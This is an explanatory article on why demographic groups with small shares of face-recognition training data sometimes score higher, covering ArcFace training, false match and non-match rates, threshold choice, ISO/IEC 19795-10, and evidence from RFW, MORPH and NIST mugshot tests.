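# When groups with a small share of the training data are recognised more accurately

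## What is training share, and why is it expected to predict accuracy?

Systems that recognise faces, facial expressions or speech learn from examples, such as photographs of known people, photographs labelled with an expression, or recordings with a transcript. Training share is the fraction of those examples that comes from one group of people, such as women or the speakers of one dialect. The shares are usually very uneven. CASIA-WebFace is a collection of about half a million celebrity photographs that researchers often use to train face-recognition networks. *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) puts its Caucasian share at 84.5% and its Indian share at 1.6%.

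The usual expectation is that a system works best for whoever supplied most of the data and worst for under-represented groups. A group counts as under-represented if its training share is well below that of the largest group, or below its share of the people the system serves. The expectation is often right. In several studies, though, a group with a small share scored higher than a group with a larger one, and what to make of those results depends on what exactly anyone expected, and why. (Group names vary between studies. "Caucasian", "White" and "lighter-skinned" do not pick out the same people, so each number belongs with its own study's label.)

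### How the three kinds of system learn

Face matching means deciding from a similarity score whether two photographs show the same person. Oddly, the network does not train on that task. Developers give it photographs labelled by identity and make it guess, for each one, which of several thousand training people it shows. The network turns a photograph into a list of numbers (512 of them in ArcFace, a standard method), which amounts to a direction in space. Each training person also has a direction, and the network's guess is the person whose direction lies nearest. Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, give the quantity that ArcFace training tries to make small, which in slightly simplified notation is

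$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_j+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_j+m)}+\sum_{i}e^{s\cos\theta_{ij}}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the angle between photograph $j$ and the person it shows, and the $\theta_{ij}$ are its angles to everyone else in the training set. The constant $s$ only sets the scale. The margin $m$ makes the correct angle count as larger than it is, so a photograph has to lie clearly closer to its own person than to anyone else before the loss gets small. Training on the whole set this way pulls photographs of the same person together and pushes photographs of different people apart.

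The list of training people is no longer used after training. Given two new photographs, the network computes a direction for each, and the system declares a match if the cosine of the angle between them reaches a set threshold. A proper test uses people who were not in the training data. Wang and Deng's earlier group built such a test, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), with separate African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian parts, and removed by hand the people they found to overlap with CASIA-WebFace or VGGFace2, another common training set. The network therefore has to rely on what it learned in training about which differences between faces tell people apart. It can learn from Indian faces in the training set which differences matter among Indian faces. It may also learn some of this from other faces, and improvement on one group that comes from training on another is called transfer.

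An expression recognition system sorts each image into one of a fixed set of categories, such as happiness, anger or surprise, and these are the same categories it was trained on. All groups share them, so much of what the system learns from one group could help it with others. But a group with many images overall can still contribute almost no angry faces. A speech recogniser outputs words and is trained by comparing them with a transcript. Speakers with different accents share most of the vocabulary but pronounce it differently.

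### What to count

A group's share of the training data, and therefore which group counts as under-represented, can depend on whether we count people or photographs. Suppose a training set has 600 people from group A with 20 photographs each, and 400 people from group B with 50 each. Group A makes up 60% of the people, but group B makes up 62.5% of the photographs, with 20,000 to group A's 12,000.

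Real training sets show a similar pattern, though less neatly. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review from the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame, gives the composition of MS1MV2, a set of images of 82,000 people. Women make up 27% of the people and 34% of the images. They are the smaller group by both measures, but they have more images per person, with an average of 84 compared with 63 for men.

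The ArcFace formula suggests that the number of photographs and the number of people both matter for face matching. The outer sum runs over photographs, so a group's weight in the average is its share of images. The inner sum runs over people, and the network can only learn to separate lookalikes from a photograph if the lookalikes are in the set. Ten thousand photographs of fifty people would give a group plenty of weight but very few lookalikes. Speech data can likewise be counted in hours or speakers, and a hundred hours from five people differs from a hundred hours from five hundred.

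A balanced training set has equal numbers of people, and usually of images, from each group. Whether a set is balanced therefore depends on who assigned the group labels. For VGGFace2, *Exploring Racial Bias within Face Recognition via per-subject Adversarially-Enabled Data Augmentation* (2020) describes a semi-automatic process in which a classifier guessed each person's race and the researchers checked the least certain cases by eye. Published shares obtained in this way are estimates. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025), Neto, Damer and colleagues measure balance by treating group membership as a matter of degree. They score each image for how strongly it resembles each of four groups, average the scores over a person's images, and find that sets with equal headcounts are unbalanced on this scale. Removing a group's high-scoring people reduced accuracy on that group much faster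 than removing its low-scoring people. If this is right, two groups with the same headcount can have quite different amounts of useful data.

### Why a larger share should help

Two easily confused arguments suggest that training share should predict accuracy. The first concerns estimation error. A system infers patterns from a finite sample, and the fewer examples it has, the less accurate those patterns are likely to be. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt called this the sample size disparity in his essay *How big data is unfair* (2014). He argued that classifiers generally improve with more data and that there is always proportionately less data about minorities, so models of minorities tend to be worse. For a simple average, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a group with a hundredth of the examples has ten times the error.

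The other argument concerns what training optimises. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, start from the fact that standard training minimises average loss. If group $k$ supplies a fraction $\alpha_k$ of the data, and $R_k(\theta)$ is the average loss on that group when the model has settings $\theta$, then the quantity to minimise is

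$$R(\theta)=\sum_k \alpha_k R_k(\theta)$$

and a group with a small $\alpha_k$ hardly affects the result. Their toy example makes the point well. Half the users sit at −1 and half at +1, the model must choose one number $\theta$ for everybody, and a user's loss is the squared distance to it. The best choice is 0, and everyone loses 1. Now put 90% of the users at −1. The best choice moves to −0.8, where the majority loses 0.04 and the minority 3.24. With plain distance in place of squared distance it is worse still, because $\theta$ jumps all the way to −1 as soon as one group is larger by any amount.

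These two arguments concern different quantities. Estimation error depends on how many examples a group has, so doubling the whole data set helps every group even though no share has changed. The problem described by the averaging argument depends on the share itself, so adding data doesn't fix it if the proportions stay the same. When a researcher varies shares within a data set of fixed size, a group's share and its number of examples change together.

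They also share a weak assumption, that the groups need different things. The toy example is built so that one number cannot suit both groups, but a face-recognition network has millions of adjustable settings and can often serve two groups without becoming less accurate on either. Hardt noted early on that the argument from sample size assumes that what the classifier learned on the general population does not transfer faithfully to the minority. If the two groups really form one homogeneous population, he wrote, extra samples from either may help both, but this exception got much less attention than the rule.

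### How the expectation took hold

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that made the subject famous, audited three commercial products for gender classification, the task of labelling a single face male or female. It did not test face matching or measure training shares. It used official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, sorted by gender and by skin type on the six-point scale that dermatologists use. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for the Chinese company Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%.

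To check whether the lower quality of the African portraits explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and a wide range of skin types. Darker-skinned women again had the highest error rates. The gap is well supported, but its cause is less certain, because the companies' documentation did not describe their training data and outsiders could not compute a training share. The paper's figures of 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned describe two public benchmarks, not the companies' training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested only that darker skin might go along with facial geometries or ways of displaying gender that were rarer in the companies' training sets. The lightest and most numerous faces also did not always have the lowest error rate. Face++ had an error rate of 0.7% on darker-skinned men and 0.8% on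 lighter-skinned men, though in a sample of this size that is a difference of about one photograph.

Public accounts lost much of this care. The 2023 review notes that press coverage generally conflated gender classification with face recognition, under headlines such as "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". Within months Zou and Schiebinger (2018), in *Design AI so that it's fair*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, had named training data "a major driver of bias in AI". They put the averaging argument in words, saying that a program will optimise for the group that appears most often because this boosts overall accuracy. They cited Gender Shades and expected retraining on its balanced portraits to improve the classifiers. They also reported that China and India supplied only 3% of the pictures in ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, despite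 having 36% of the world's population.

Wang and Deng applied this argument to face matching, repeating parts of it almost word for word. They wrote that training data was a major driver of bias in face recognition, and that East Asia and India together contributed just 8% of the data in commonly used training sets, despite having 44% of the world's population. The 8% is consistent with the earlier RFW paper, where the Asian and Indian shares of CASIA-WebFace, VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M add up to 4.2%, 10.0% and 9.2% respectively. To remove this source of bias, they built two training sets that the field still uses. BUPT-Globalface roughly follows the distribution of the world's population, and BUPT-Balancedface has about 7,000 people from each of four groups.

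By then, researchers treated the expectation almost as an axiom. The 2023 review quotes some who held that skewed data is "bound to produce biased models". Developers still act on this expectation. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) trains on a set balanced over four ethnicities and uses BUPT-Globalface as the unbalanced alternative. *SynthFaces* (2026) offers a new balanced set, which gives smaller gaps between groups but lower overall accuracy.

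### Two claims under one sentence

"Training share drives accuracy" can mean that groups with larger shares score higher than groups with smaller ones (the ranking claim), or that a given group's score rises when its own share rises (the added-data claim). People switch between the two without noticing and tend to treat evidence for either as evidence for both.

A made-up case shows how the added-data claim can hold while the ranking claim fails. Suppose a group's error is a fixed floor plus $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is its number of people in the training set. (Real error curves need not have this shape.) Group A has a floor of 6% and group B a floor of 3%. In a set of 10,000 people, A supplies 9,000 and B 1,000. The errors are 7.1% for A and 6.2% for B, so the group with a tenth of the data does better, contrary to the ranking claim. If the set is instead split evenly, B's error falls to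 4.4% and A's rises to 7.4%, as the added-data claim predicts. Balancing this set to even out the scores would therefore more than triple the gap between the groups.

When Wang and colleagues trained ArcFace on CASIA-WebFace, which is 1.6% Indian and 11.3% African, it reached 88.00% accuracy on RFW's Indian faces and 84.93% on its African faces. This goes against the ranking claim. Wang and Deng later held the training set at 12,000 people and raised the Caucasian portion from 40% to 70%. A conventionally trained network's accuracy on Caucasian faces rose from 89.67% to 90.67%, a modest increase in the direction the added-data claim predicts. Wang and Deng did not believe that numbers alone determine accuracy. They judged Asians the hardest group to recognise, even though Asians far outnumber Indians and Africans in BUPT-Globalface.

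A result that fits the ranking claim can also mislead. In the same CASIA-WebFace test, Caucasian faces had both the largest share and the highest score, 92.15%, as the claim predicts. But a group can score highest because its test photographs are clearer or its floor is lower, and then its large share explains little of its lead. Separating these explanations requires a comparison that changes only the share.

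## How can the choice of error measure decide which group looks better?

A face-matching system can make two kinds of mistake. It can fail to match two photographs of the same person, or it can match photographs of two different people. One group can do better than another on the first and worse on the second, even with the same system and test photographs. Saying that a group "scores higher" is therefore unclear unless the speaker specifies which mistake they counted.

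### Two error rates and two summaries

The false match rate (FMR) is the fraction of impostor pairs, photographs of two different people, that the system wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the fraction of genuine pairs, two photographs of one person, that it wrongly declares different people. Both depend on the decision threshold $T$ that a similarity score has to reach. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study of 189 algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the formulas

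$$\mathrm{FMR}(T)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(v_i-T),\qquad \mathrm{FNMR}(T)=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(u_i-T)$$

where the $v_i$ are the scores of $M$ impostor pairs and the $u_i$ those of $N$ genuine pairs. $H$ is 1 if the number in brackets is zero or more and 0 otherwise, so the sums simply count scores that reach the threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false matches and more missed ones.

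Researchers often want a summary that does not depend on the choice of threshold $T$. One is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the share of genuine pairs accepted against the FMR as $T$ varies over all its possible values. The area under the curve (AUC) reduces the curve to one number, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Each point on the curve corresponds to a threshold, but the plot does not show which one, and this causes most of the problems described below.

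The other summary is d-prime, the distance between the mean genuine and mean impostor scores, divided by their pooled spread. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) gives it as

$$d'=\frac{|\mu_G-\mu_I|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_G^2+\sigma_I^2)/2}}$$

with $\mu$ for the means, $\sigma$ for the standard deviations, and $G$ and $I$ for genuine and impostor. There is no threshold in it at all.

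### Identical curves, different errors

In an invented example with two groups, impostor and genuine scores each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, impostor scores average 0 and genuine scores average 6. In group B, both averages are 0.5 higher, so two photographs from B tend to score higher whether or not they show the same person.

| Group | Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
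|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.72 | 0.010% | 1.13% |
| B, at A's threshold | 3.72 | 0.064% | 0.27% |
| B, at its own threshold | 4.22 | 0.010% | 1.13% |

At the shared threshold, B has about a quarter as many missed matches as A but more than six times as many false matches. The system therefore looks better for B if we consider only missed matches. Yet d-prime is 6 for both groups, because the extra 0.5 cancels when we subtract one mean from the other. The ROC curves are also identical, because any threshold for A gives the same pair of error rates as a threshold 0.5 higher for B.

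Error measures can rank groups differently on real data. *Impact of Blur and Resolution* found the largest d-prime for African-American men, followed by Caucasian men, African-American women and Caucasian women. When all groups shared one threshold, Caucasian men had the lowest false match rate, followed by African-American men, Caucasian women and African-American women. Within each sex, African Americans therefore had a larger d-prime than Caucasians but also a higher false match rate. Grother and colleagues found that black faces in American mugshots had the lowest false non-match rates but elevated false match rates. Researchers had already measured the same combination on MORPH, another mugshot collection.

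In *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019) found that the error measure could change which group looked better. They tested four algorithms on East Asian and Caucasian faces photographed under the same conditions at one university. For one recent network, the AUC was slightly higher on East Asian faces (0.99989) than on Caucasian faces (0.99967). But at false match rates below 0.1%, where many systems have to operate, the network did better on Caucasian faces. The AUC averages over the whole ROC curve, including false match rates too high for any security system, and a difference of two hundredths of a percentage point is hardly an advantage. The threshold result was clearer, with all four algorithms needing a higher threshold for East Asian faces to reach the same false match rate.

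Two groups with the same d-prime can still have different ROC curves. Suppose a group C has the same averages as A, but its impostor scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 and its genuine scores one of about 0.56. Its d-prime is still 6. If we set a separate threshold for each group to get an FMR of 0.01%, C misses 1.8% of genuine pairs and A misses 1.13%. At the shared threshold of 3.72, C's FMR is about 0.21%, about twenty times A's. Means and spreads mostly describe the bulk of the scores, while false matches come from the few impostor pairs in the upper tail.

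The field has two terms for this distinction. *Differential performance* is a difference between groups' score distributions, and *differential outcomes* are differences in error rates at a given threshold, as *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020), a survey, explains. (The newer international standard uses "differential performance" for the error rates, so the phrase now needs checking wherever it appears.)

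### One threshold for everyone, or one for each group

The last row of the table assumes that B can have its own threshold, but deployed systems rarely allow this. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, explains that a system usually cannot change its settings according to who is in the photograph. The same threshold of 3.72 therefore applies to everyone, and the shift in scores that the ROC curve does not show gives the groups different error rates.

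Grother and colleagues complained that most academic studies fixed the false match rate (FMR) and compared the groups' false non-match rates (FNMRs). This requires a separate threshold for each group, which removes the gap in false matches and misstates how many missed matches people would actually experience. They advised discounting an earlier study that had found better results for men, older people and whites, partly because it compared groups in this way and partly because its algorithms were inaccurate. They recommended reporting both error rates for each group at the one threshold the system uses. This matters most for false matches, because they found that FMRs often differed between groups by factors of 10 to over 100, while FNMRs usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

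NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running table of results, still fixes each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.003% and compares groups at that setting. In *Fairness in Biometrics*, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020) called using a single threshold for all groups the most sensible approach for operational conditions, but objected to comparing groups at only one threshold. The invented groups illustrate the problem, because the disparity between them depends on the threshold. B has about three times A's false matches at a lax threshold of 2, and about nine times as many at a strict 4.5.

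A group can also have a higher error rate because it is a minority in the data used to set the threshold, even if it had an ample share of the training data. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold for an overall FMR of 0.01%, using impostor pairs of which 90% come from A and 10% from B. The threshold is then about 3.83, and B's FMR is 0.043%, over four times the target. Robinson, Livitz and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Face Recognition* about real evaluation sets, where the majority has the most influence on the threshold.

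Robinson and colleagues saw group-specific thresholds as a remedy. They built a test set with eight equal subgroups, defined by sex and ethnicity, and used it to test a network trained on CASIA-WebFace. With a shared threshold, false match rates differed about twofold between subgroups. Separate thresholds brought every subgroup close to the target rate and slightly raised the share of genuine pairs accepted. For Asian women, at a target false match rate of 1%, that share rose from 51.6% to 52.4%.

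How to test systems and how to build them are separate disputes. A test with a separate threshold for each group is the right test if the operator also uses separate thresholds. Otherwise, it describes a system that is not in use. Using separate thresholds requires the operator to know or guess each person's group, and the standard discussed below would class the practice as "differential treatment", a different set of actions for people according to their group. Grother and colleagues considered user-specific thresholds and rejected them.

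### What an accuracy score on RFW measures

RFW usually yields one accuracy figure for each group. Each of its four parts has about 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs, divided into ten portions. As *An information-theoretic learning model based on importance sampling* (2023) describes, researchers choose a threshold on nine portions, apply it to the tenth, and repeat until they have tested every portion. They do this separately for each group, so each group has its own thresholds.

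Since half the pairs are genuine, accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\mathrm{FMR}+\mathrm{FNMR}}{2}$$

The best thresholds for the invented groups A and B are 3.0 and 3.5, halfway between their means, and both groups then have an accuracy of 99.87%. Using a shared threshold would not by itself stop accuracy from hiding the difference in false matches. At 3.72, accuracy is 99.43% for A and 99.83% for B, so B looks better even though its false match rate is six times A's. This happens because accuracy counts a false match and a missed match as equally bad, and missed matches are far more common here. Both error rates have to be reported side by side to show the trade-off.

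The RFW pairs are also unusually difficult. Wang and colleagues selected them that way because easy pairs had pushed scores on older tests close to 100%. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (2024) notes that a face-recognition network picked out the most similar impostors, and replaces them with random pairs to avoid a possible selection bias. Some selection is reasonable, though. Grother and colleagues showed that random pairing understates the false match rate, since it mostly compares people of different ages, sexes and origins. They cite a US government study in which matching impostors on age, sex and race raised the rate a hundredfold. Still, an error rate measured on the hardest pairs is not the rate to expect at a border gate.

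A sample of 3,000 impostor pairs is also too small to measure very low rates well. By a statistical rule of thumb, if there are no errors in $n$ independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Here that is 0.1%, ten times the FMR in the worked example. Wang and colleagues also recommended ROC curves over all possible pairs, some 50 million impostor pairs per group, but the quick accuracy figure became the common choice.

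This limits what we can conclude from the CASIA-WebFace result, in which Indian faces were recognised more accurately than African faces. A simple shift in scores cannot have produced that gap, because separate thresholds would have compensated for it. The network separated RFW's difficult Indian pairs better than its difficult African pairs, but the accuracy figures do not show whether Indian faces would have had fewer false matches in a system with one threshold.

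### What the standard asks for

Vemury and Howard's *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (2022) pointed out that there was no standard way to measure demographic fairness in biometric systems. ISO/IEC published a standard for this in October 2024, ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10*. It requires testers to write a plan beforehand that names the groups, the error measures and the size of difference they are interested in. It treats differences in false positives and in false negatives as separate quantities, and includes sections on choosing a threshold and reporting how the operator manages it. It sets no limit on how large a difference is acceptable, gives no guidance on finding causes, and does not cover systems that estimate emotion. ISO/IEC already lists it as due for revision.

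The standard lets testers express the difference between two groups by subtraction or as a ratio, and this choice also affects which type of error looks worse. In the worked example, subtraction gives a gap of 0.86 percentage points for missed matches and 0.054 points for false matches, so missed matches look about sixteen times worse. The ratios are 4.2 for missed matches and 6.4 for false matches, which makes false matches look worse.

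For more than two groups, one of the standard's measures is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. With $D$ groups, error rates $e_i$ and average rate $\bar e$, it is

$$G=\frac{D}{D-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|e_i-e_j|}{2D^2\,\bar e}$$

A score of zero means that the groups have equal error rates. Groups A and B score 0.73 for false matches and 0.61 for missed matches. A different group is worse off on each measure, but the scores don't show which. Vemury and Howard gave another reason not to read such scores alone. A system that declares every pair a match has a false match rate of 100% for all groups, so it counts as perfectly fair.

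*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, from August 2026, reports that most studies still give accuracy at group-specific thresholds, and calls the results "overly optimistic" about fairness. According to the paper, the ISO standard recommends one global threshold, with the FMR and FNMR calculated for each group. The choice can change which network looks fairer. When the researchers replaced a standard ArcFace network with a deeper one, average accuracy on RFW rose from 95.43% to 95.99%, and its standard deviation across the four groups fell from 0.93 to 0.67 points, so the deeper network looked both more accurate and fairer. At a global threshold it was less fair on both types of error, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.64 to 0.88 for false matches and from 0.135 to 0.157 for missed matches.

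The false-match part of that comparison is fragile. The paper's Gini values for false matches on RFW come in steps of about 0.06, as they would if there were only eleven false matches divided among four groups. Moving two of them from one group to another could produce the whole rise. But both coefficients also rose on two other test sets, BFW and VGGFace2, which makes the conclusion more believable. The paper leaves out the error rates of the individual groups, on the grounds that the coefficients already summarise them, so readers can't tell which group did better on which kind of error.

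### Whom each error harms

If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner tries again or types a code. A traveller rejected by an airport gate may have to wait for an officer. Grother and colleagues describe these missed matches as an inconvenience that a second attempt can usually fix, though a group with four times the FNMR experiences it four times as often. A false match lets a stranger into the phone. In some access systems impostors almost never try to get in, so the FNMR is practically the only rate that matters.

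The stakes change when a system searches a database for a face, because a false match can lead to the accusation, detention or deportation of an innocent person. A missed match may benefit the person the system fails to recognise, such as someone applying for a visa under a second name. NIST's 2025 explanation cites the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose surveillance system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

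Searching also magnifies small false match rates, because each search makes many comparisons. Suppose a camera compares each passer-by with a watchlist of 1,000 people from the passer-by's own group, and the comparisons are independent. At the shared threshold of 3.72, a person from group A who isn't on the watchlist has about a 9% chance of triggering at least one false match. For such a person from group B, the group that looked better on missed matches, the chance is about 47%.

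Some police searches use no threshold. The system always returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as fifty, and an investigator decides among them. Grother and colleagues note that the algorithm's false match rate then hardly matters, and the risk of a false accusation depends on how well the investigator can tell the faces apart.

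## Which under-represented groups have scored higher in face matching?

In the CASIA-WebFace test, Indian faces scored higher than African faces, though their share of the training data was about a seventh as large. In a 2019 study of mugshots, one network did at least as well on African-Americans as on Caucasians, who were far more numerous in its training data. In a later test, Indian faces came second of four groups, though they made up 2.6% of the network's training data. The training shares in these last two cases are rough estimates. In the US government's tests, Black faces in mugshots had the lowest rate of missed matches, but that result comes without estimates of the training shares, so it bears on the ranking claim only indirectly.

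### African-Americans in the MORPH mugshots

Early research on race and face matching was limited and contradictory. Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, cite a 2009 review of 25 works that reached no conclusion on whether any racial group was harder to recognise, and had enough data to compare only Caucasians and East Asians. Another paper from the same year reported that non-Caucasian groups were generally easier to verify, except for Black people. In 2012, three commercial algorithms were all least accurate on the Black people in a large set of Florida mugshots. Krishnapriya and colleagues knew of no earlier publication in which African-Americans had a better ROC curve than Caucasians, but their own study produced two such curves.

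They used MORPH, a collection of police photographs that other researchers had assembled from public records in the mid-2000s to study ageing. After cleaning, they had 42,620 photographs of 10,350 African-Americans and 10,611 photographs of 2,769 Caucasians. They ran these through four matchers. Two were commercial products, COTS-A and the more recent COTS-B, whose licences did not allow the researchers to name them. The other two were public networks, VGG, trained on the VGGFace collection, and ResNet, trained on VGGFace2. Photographs that a matcher could not process might have skewed the comparison, but there were very few. COTS-A had the most failures, at 0.24% of the Caucasian photographs and 0.26% of the African-American ones.

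On all four matchers, pairs of photographs of African-Americans tended to get higher similarity scores than pairs of photographs of Caucasians, whether the pairs showed the same person or different people. The invented groups A and B differed in the same way. At any single threshold that a real system might use, African-Americans therefore had more false matches and fewer missed matches.

Unlike A and B, the two groups had different ROC curves. To reach a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, every matcher needed a higher threshold for African-Americans than for Caucasians. On COTS-A and VGG, African-Americans lost more genuine matches to the higher threshold than they gained from their higher genuine scores, so Caucasians had the better curve. The reverse was true on COTS-B and ResNet, where African-Americans had the better curve, even though the underlying pattern of errors was the same on all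 four matchers.

ResNet matters most here because the racial make-up of its training data, VGGFace2, has been estimated. Krishnapriya and colleagues looked through the dataset by hand and estimated that it had five to six Caucasians for every African-American. Yet ResNet scored higher for African-Americans (d-prime 6.69) than for Caucasians (6.59). The researchers concluded that balanced training data was not required for balanced or better accuracy, "at least in this instance".

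One counterexample is enough to support that modest conclusion, but the size of the African-American lead is less certain. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spreads, the two d-prime values would mean missing 0.15% of African-American genuine pairs and 0.20% of Caucasian ones at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. The real distributions were not quite normal, and the paper gives no margin of error. A rough calculation that assumes normal scores and counts each person as a single observation puts the standard error of the difference at a little over 0.05, so chance could plausibly have produced the d-prime gap of 0.10. Krishnapriya and colleagues called the two values comparable. It is safer to read the result as parity, which still counts against the ranking claim, because that claim predicts a clear Caucasian lead when Caucasians are five or six times as numerous.

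VGGFace wasn't designed for demographic balance either, but the network trained on it produced the better curve for Caucasians. VGG and ResNet also differ in design and in the size of their training sets, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. It does suggest that knowing a training set is unbalanced is not enough to predict which group will score higher.

The researchers checked whether image quality had affected the comparison, using software that grades photographs against the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules for travel documents. Just over 48% of the African-American photographs passed, compared with just over 57% of the Caucasian ones, and brightness seemed to be the main difference. Keeping only the photographs that passed improved accuracy for both groups, mostly because fewer genuine pairs had very low scores. The Caucasian lead on COTS-A shrank,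 and it almost disappeared at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

African-Americans therefore did well on ResNet even though the software rated their photographs as worse, so better photographs, at least by the software's ratings, do not explain the result. But software that grades brightness might mark down a well-lit photograph of a dark face, and Krishnapriya and colleagues warned that another tool could give different pass rates.

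The matching results also pool men and women. In many tests women have higher error rates than men, so a different mix of the sexes in the two groups could affect the comparison. In the later study of blur and resolution, African-Americans had the larger d-prime among both men and women, which somewhat reduces this concern.

### Indian faces and a network trained on MS1MV3

The second case has a much larger training set and four groups instead of two. Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, trained 16 networks of the same design with the ArcFace loss. They trained one of these on MS1MV3, which has about 5 million photographs of some 91,000 people, and tested it on RFW.

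| Group | Training share | Accuracy on RFW | Wrong pairs out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 76.3% | 99.02% | 59 |
| African | 14.5% | 96.75% | 195 |
| Asian | 6.6% | 96.42% | 215 |
| Indian | 2.6% | 97.32% | 161 |

If the ranking claim held exactly, accuracy would fall from the top row to the bottom. It falls across the first three rows, but the group in the last row, which has the smallest share, scores higher than the two above it. The claim therefore holds for four of the six pairs of groups. If the shares refer to people, the network was trained on about 2,400 Indians and 13,200 Africans.

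Indian faces score only 0.57 percentage points higher than African faces. This gap could be due to chance, depending on how many pairs the test contains, and papers report different counts. Kolla and Savadamuthu give 6,000 genuine and 6,000 impostor pairs for each group, twice the usual count for RFW.

Judging by the reported accuracies, the test must have used 6,000 pairs per group in total, as assumed in the last column of the table. An accuracy measured on 6,000 pairs is always a multiple of one sixtieth of a percentage point, so when rounded to two decimals it can end only in 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8. All 64 reported accuracies, from 16 networks on four groups, fit this pattern. With 12,000 pairs, about a third should have ended in 1, 4, 6 or 9.

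The usual test for a difference between two proportions then gives

$$z=\frac{0.9732-0.9675}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.9732\times 0.0268}{6000}+\dfrac{0.9675\times 0.0325}{6000}}}\approx 1.8$$

where $z$ is the gap divided by its standard error. If the network were really equally accurate on both groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. With 12,000 pairs, $z$ would have been 2.6 and the figure about 1%, so the miscount would have made the result look considerably firmer than it is.

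Even the 7% probably makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is. The formula treats the pairs as independent, but the same person can appear in more than one pair. It also ignores the randomness of training, since a second network trained on the same photographs from a different random start would score slightly differently. And nobody predicted this reversal in advance, so a reader might have noticed any of several others instead.

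In the table, Indian faces scored higher than Asian faces, which had two and a half times the training share. That gap has a $z$ of 2.8 and is unlikely to be chance. Caucasian faces scored higher than Indian faces, with a $z$ of about 7. The scores for African and Asian faces are too close to tell which group did better.

The Indian–African order is also more believable because it has appeared before. In the CASIA-WebFace test by Wang and colleagues, Indian faces scored 3.07 points higher than African faces. The same formula gives $z = 4.9$, which practically rules out chance in the choice of pairs. But both tests used RFW, so if its Indian pairs happen to be easier than its African pairs, Indian faces would score higher in both for a reason unrelated to training.

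The groups' shares of the training data seem to have little to do with the order. Kolla and Savadamuthu trained another network on equal numbers of people from each group, and the four groups came in the same order, with Caucasian faces first and Indian faces 0.63 points ahead of African faces. Caucasians' first place in the table fits the ranking claim but is therefore only weak evidence for it.

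Kolla and Savadamuthu took the training shares from the paper that introduced RFW, which gives them for MS-Celeb-1M. Other researchers made MS1MV3 by cleaning that collection, which may have changed the shares somewhat and could distort the comparison. But cleaning would have had to change the ratio of Indians to Africans more than fivefold to make their shares equal.

A more serious possibility is that some people in RFW also appear in the training data. RFW's makers checked for this with CASIA-WebFace and VGGFace2, but Kolla and Savadamuthu do not mention a similar check for MS1MV3. If the datasets do overlap, the network had already learned to recognise some of the people in the test, and its measured accuracy would be too high for the groups with the most overlap.

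The sex ratio in RFW probably lowered the scores for Indian faces relative to African faces. Kolla and Savadamuthu used a classifier to estimate the sex of everyone in RFW, and it labelled only 1.62% of the African part as women, compared with 25.53% of the Indian part. If women are harder to match, as many tests have found, the African part had an advantage, but Indian faces still scored higher.

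All these accuracies use a separate threshold for each group, so they don't show whether false match rates would differ at a shared threshold. Kolla and Savadamuthu also calculated the threshold that would give each group a false match rate of 0.1%, expressed as a cosine distance, which is smaller for more similar faces. The MS1MV3 network's threshold was largest for Caucasians, which means that it kept different Caucasians further apart than different members of the other groups. With one strict threshold for everyone, Indian, African and Asian faces would all have more false matches than Caucasian faces. Indian faces had the second-highest accuracy, but they would not necessarily have the second-lowest false match rate.

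### Black faces in NIST's mugshot tests

The largest body of evidence comes from NIST. Grother and colleagues tested algorithms as submitted by 99 developers, mostly companies. Police mugshots in the United States come with a race label, so the researchers could compare four groups directly. Black faces had the lowest false non-match rates, followed by white faces, and Asian and American Indian faces had the highest.

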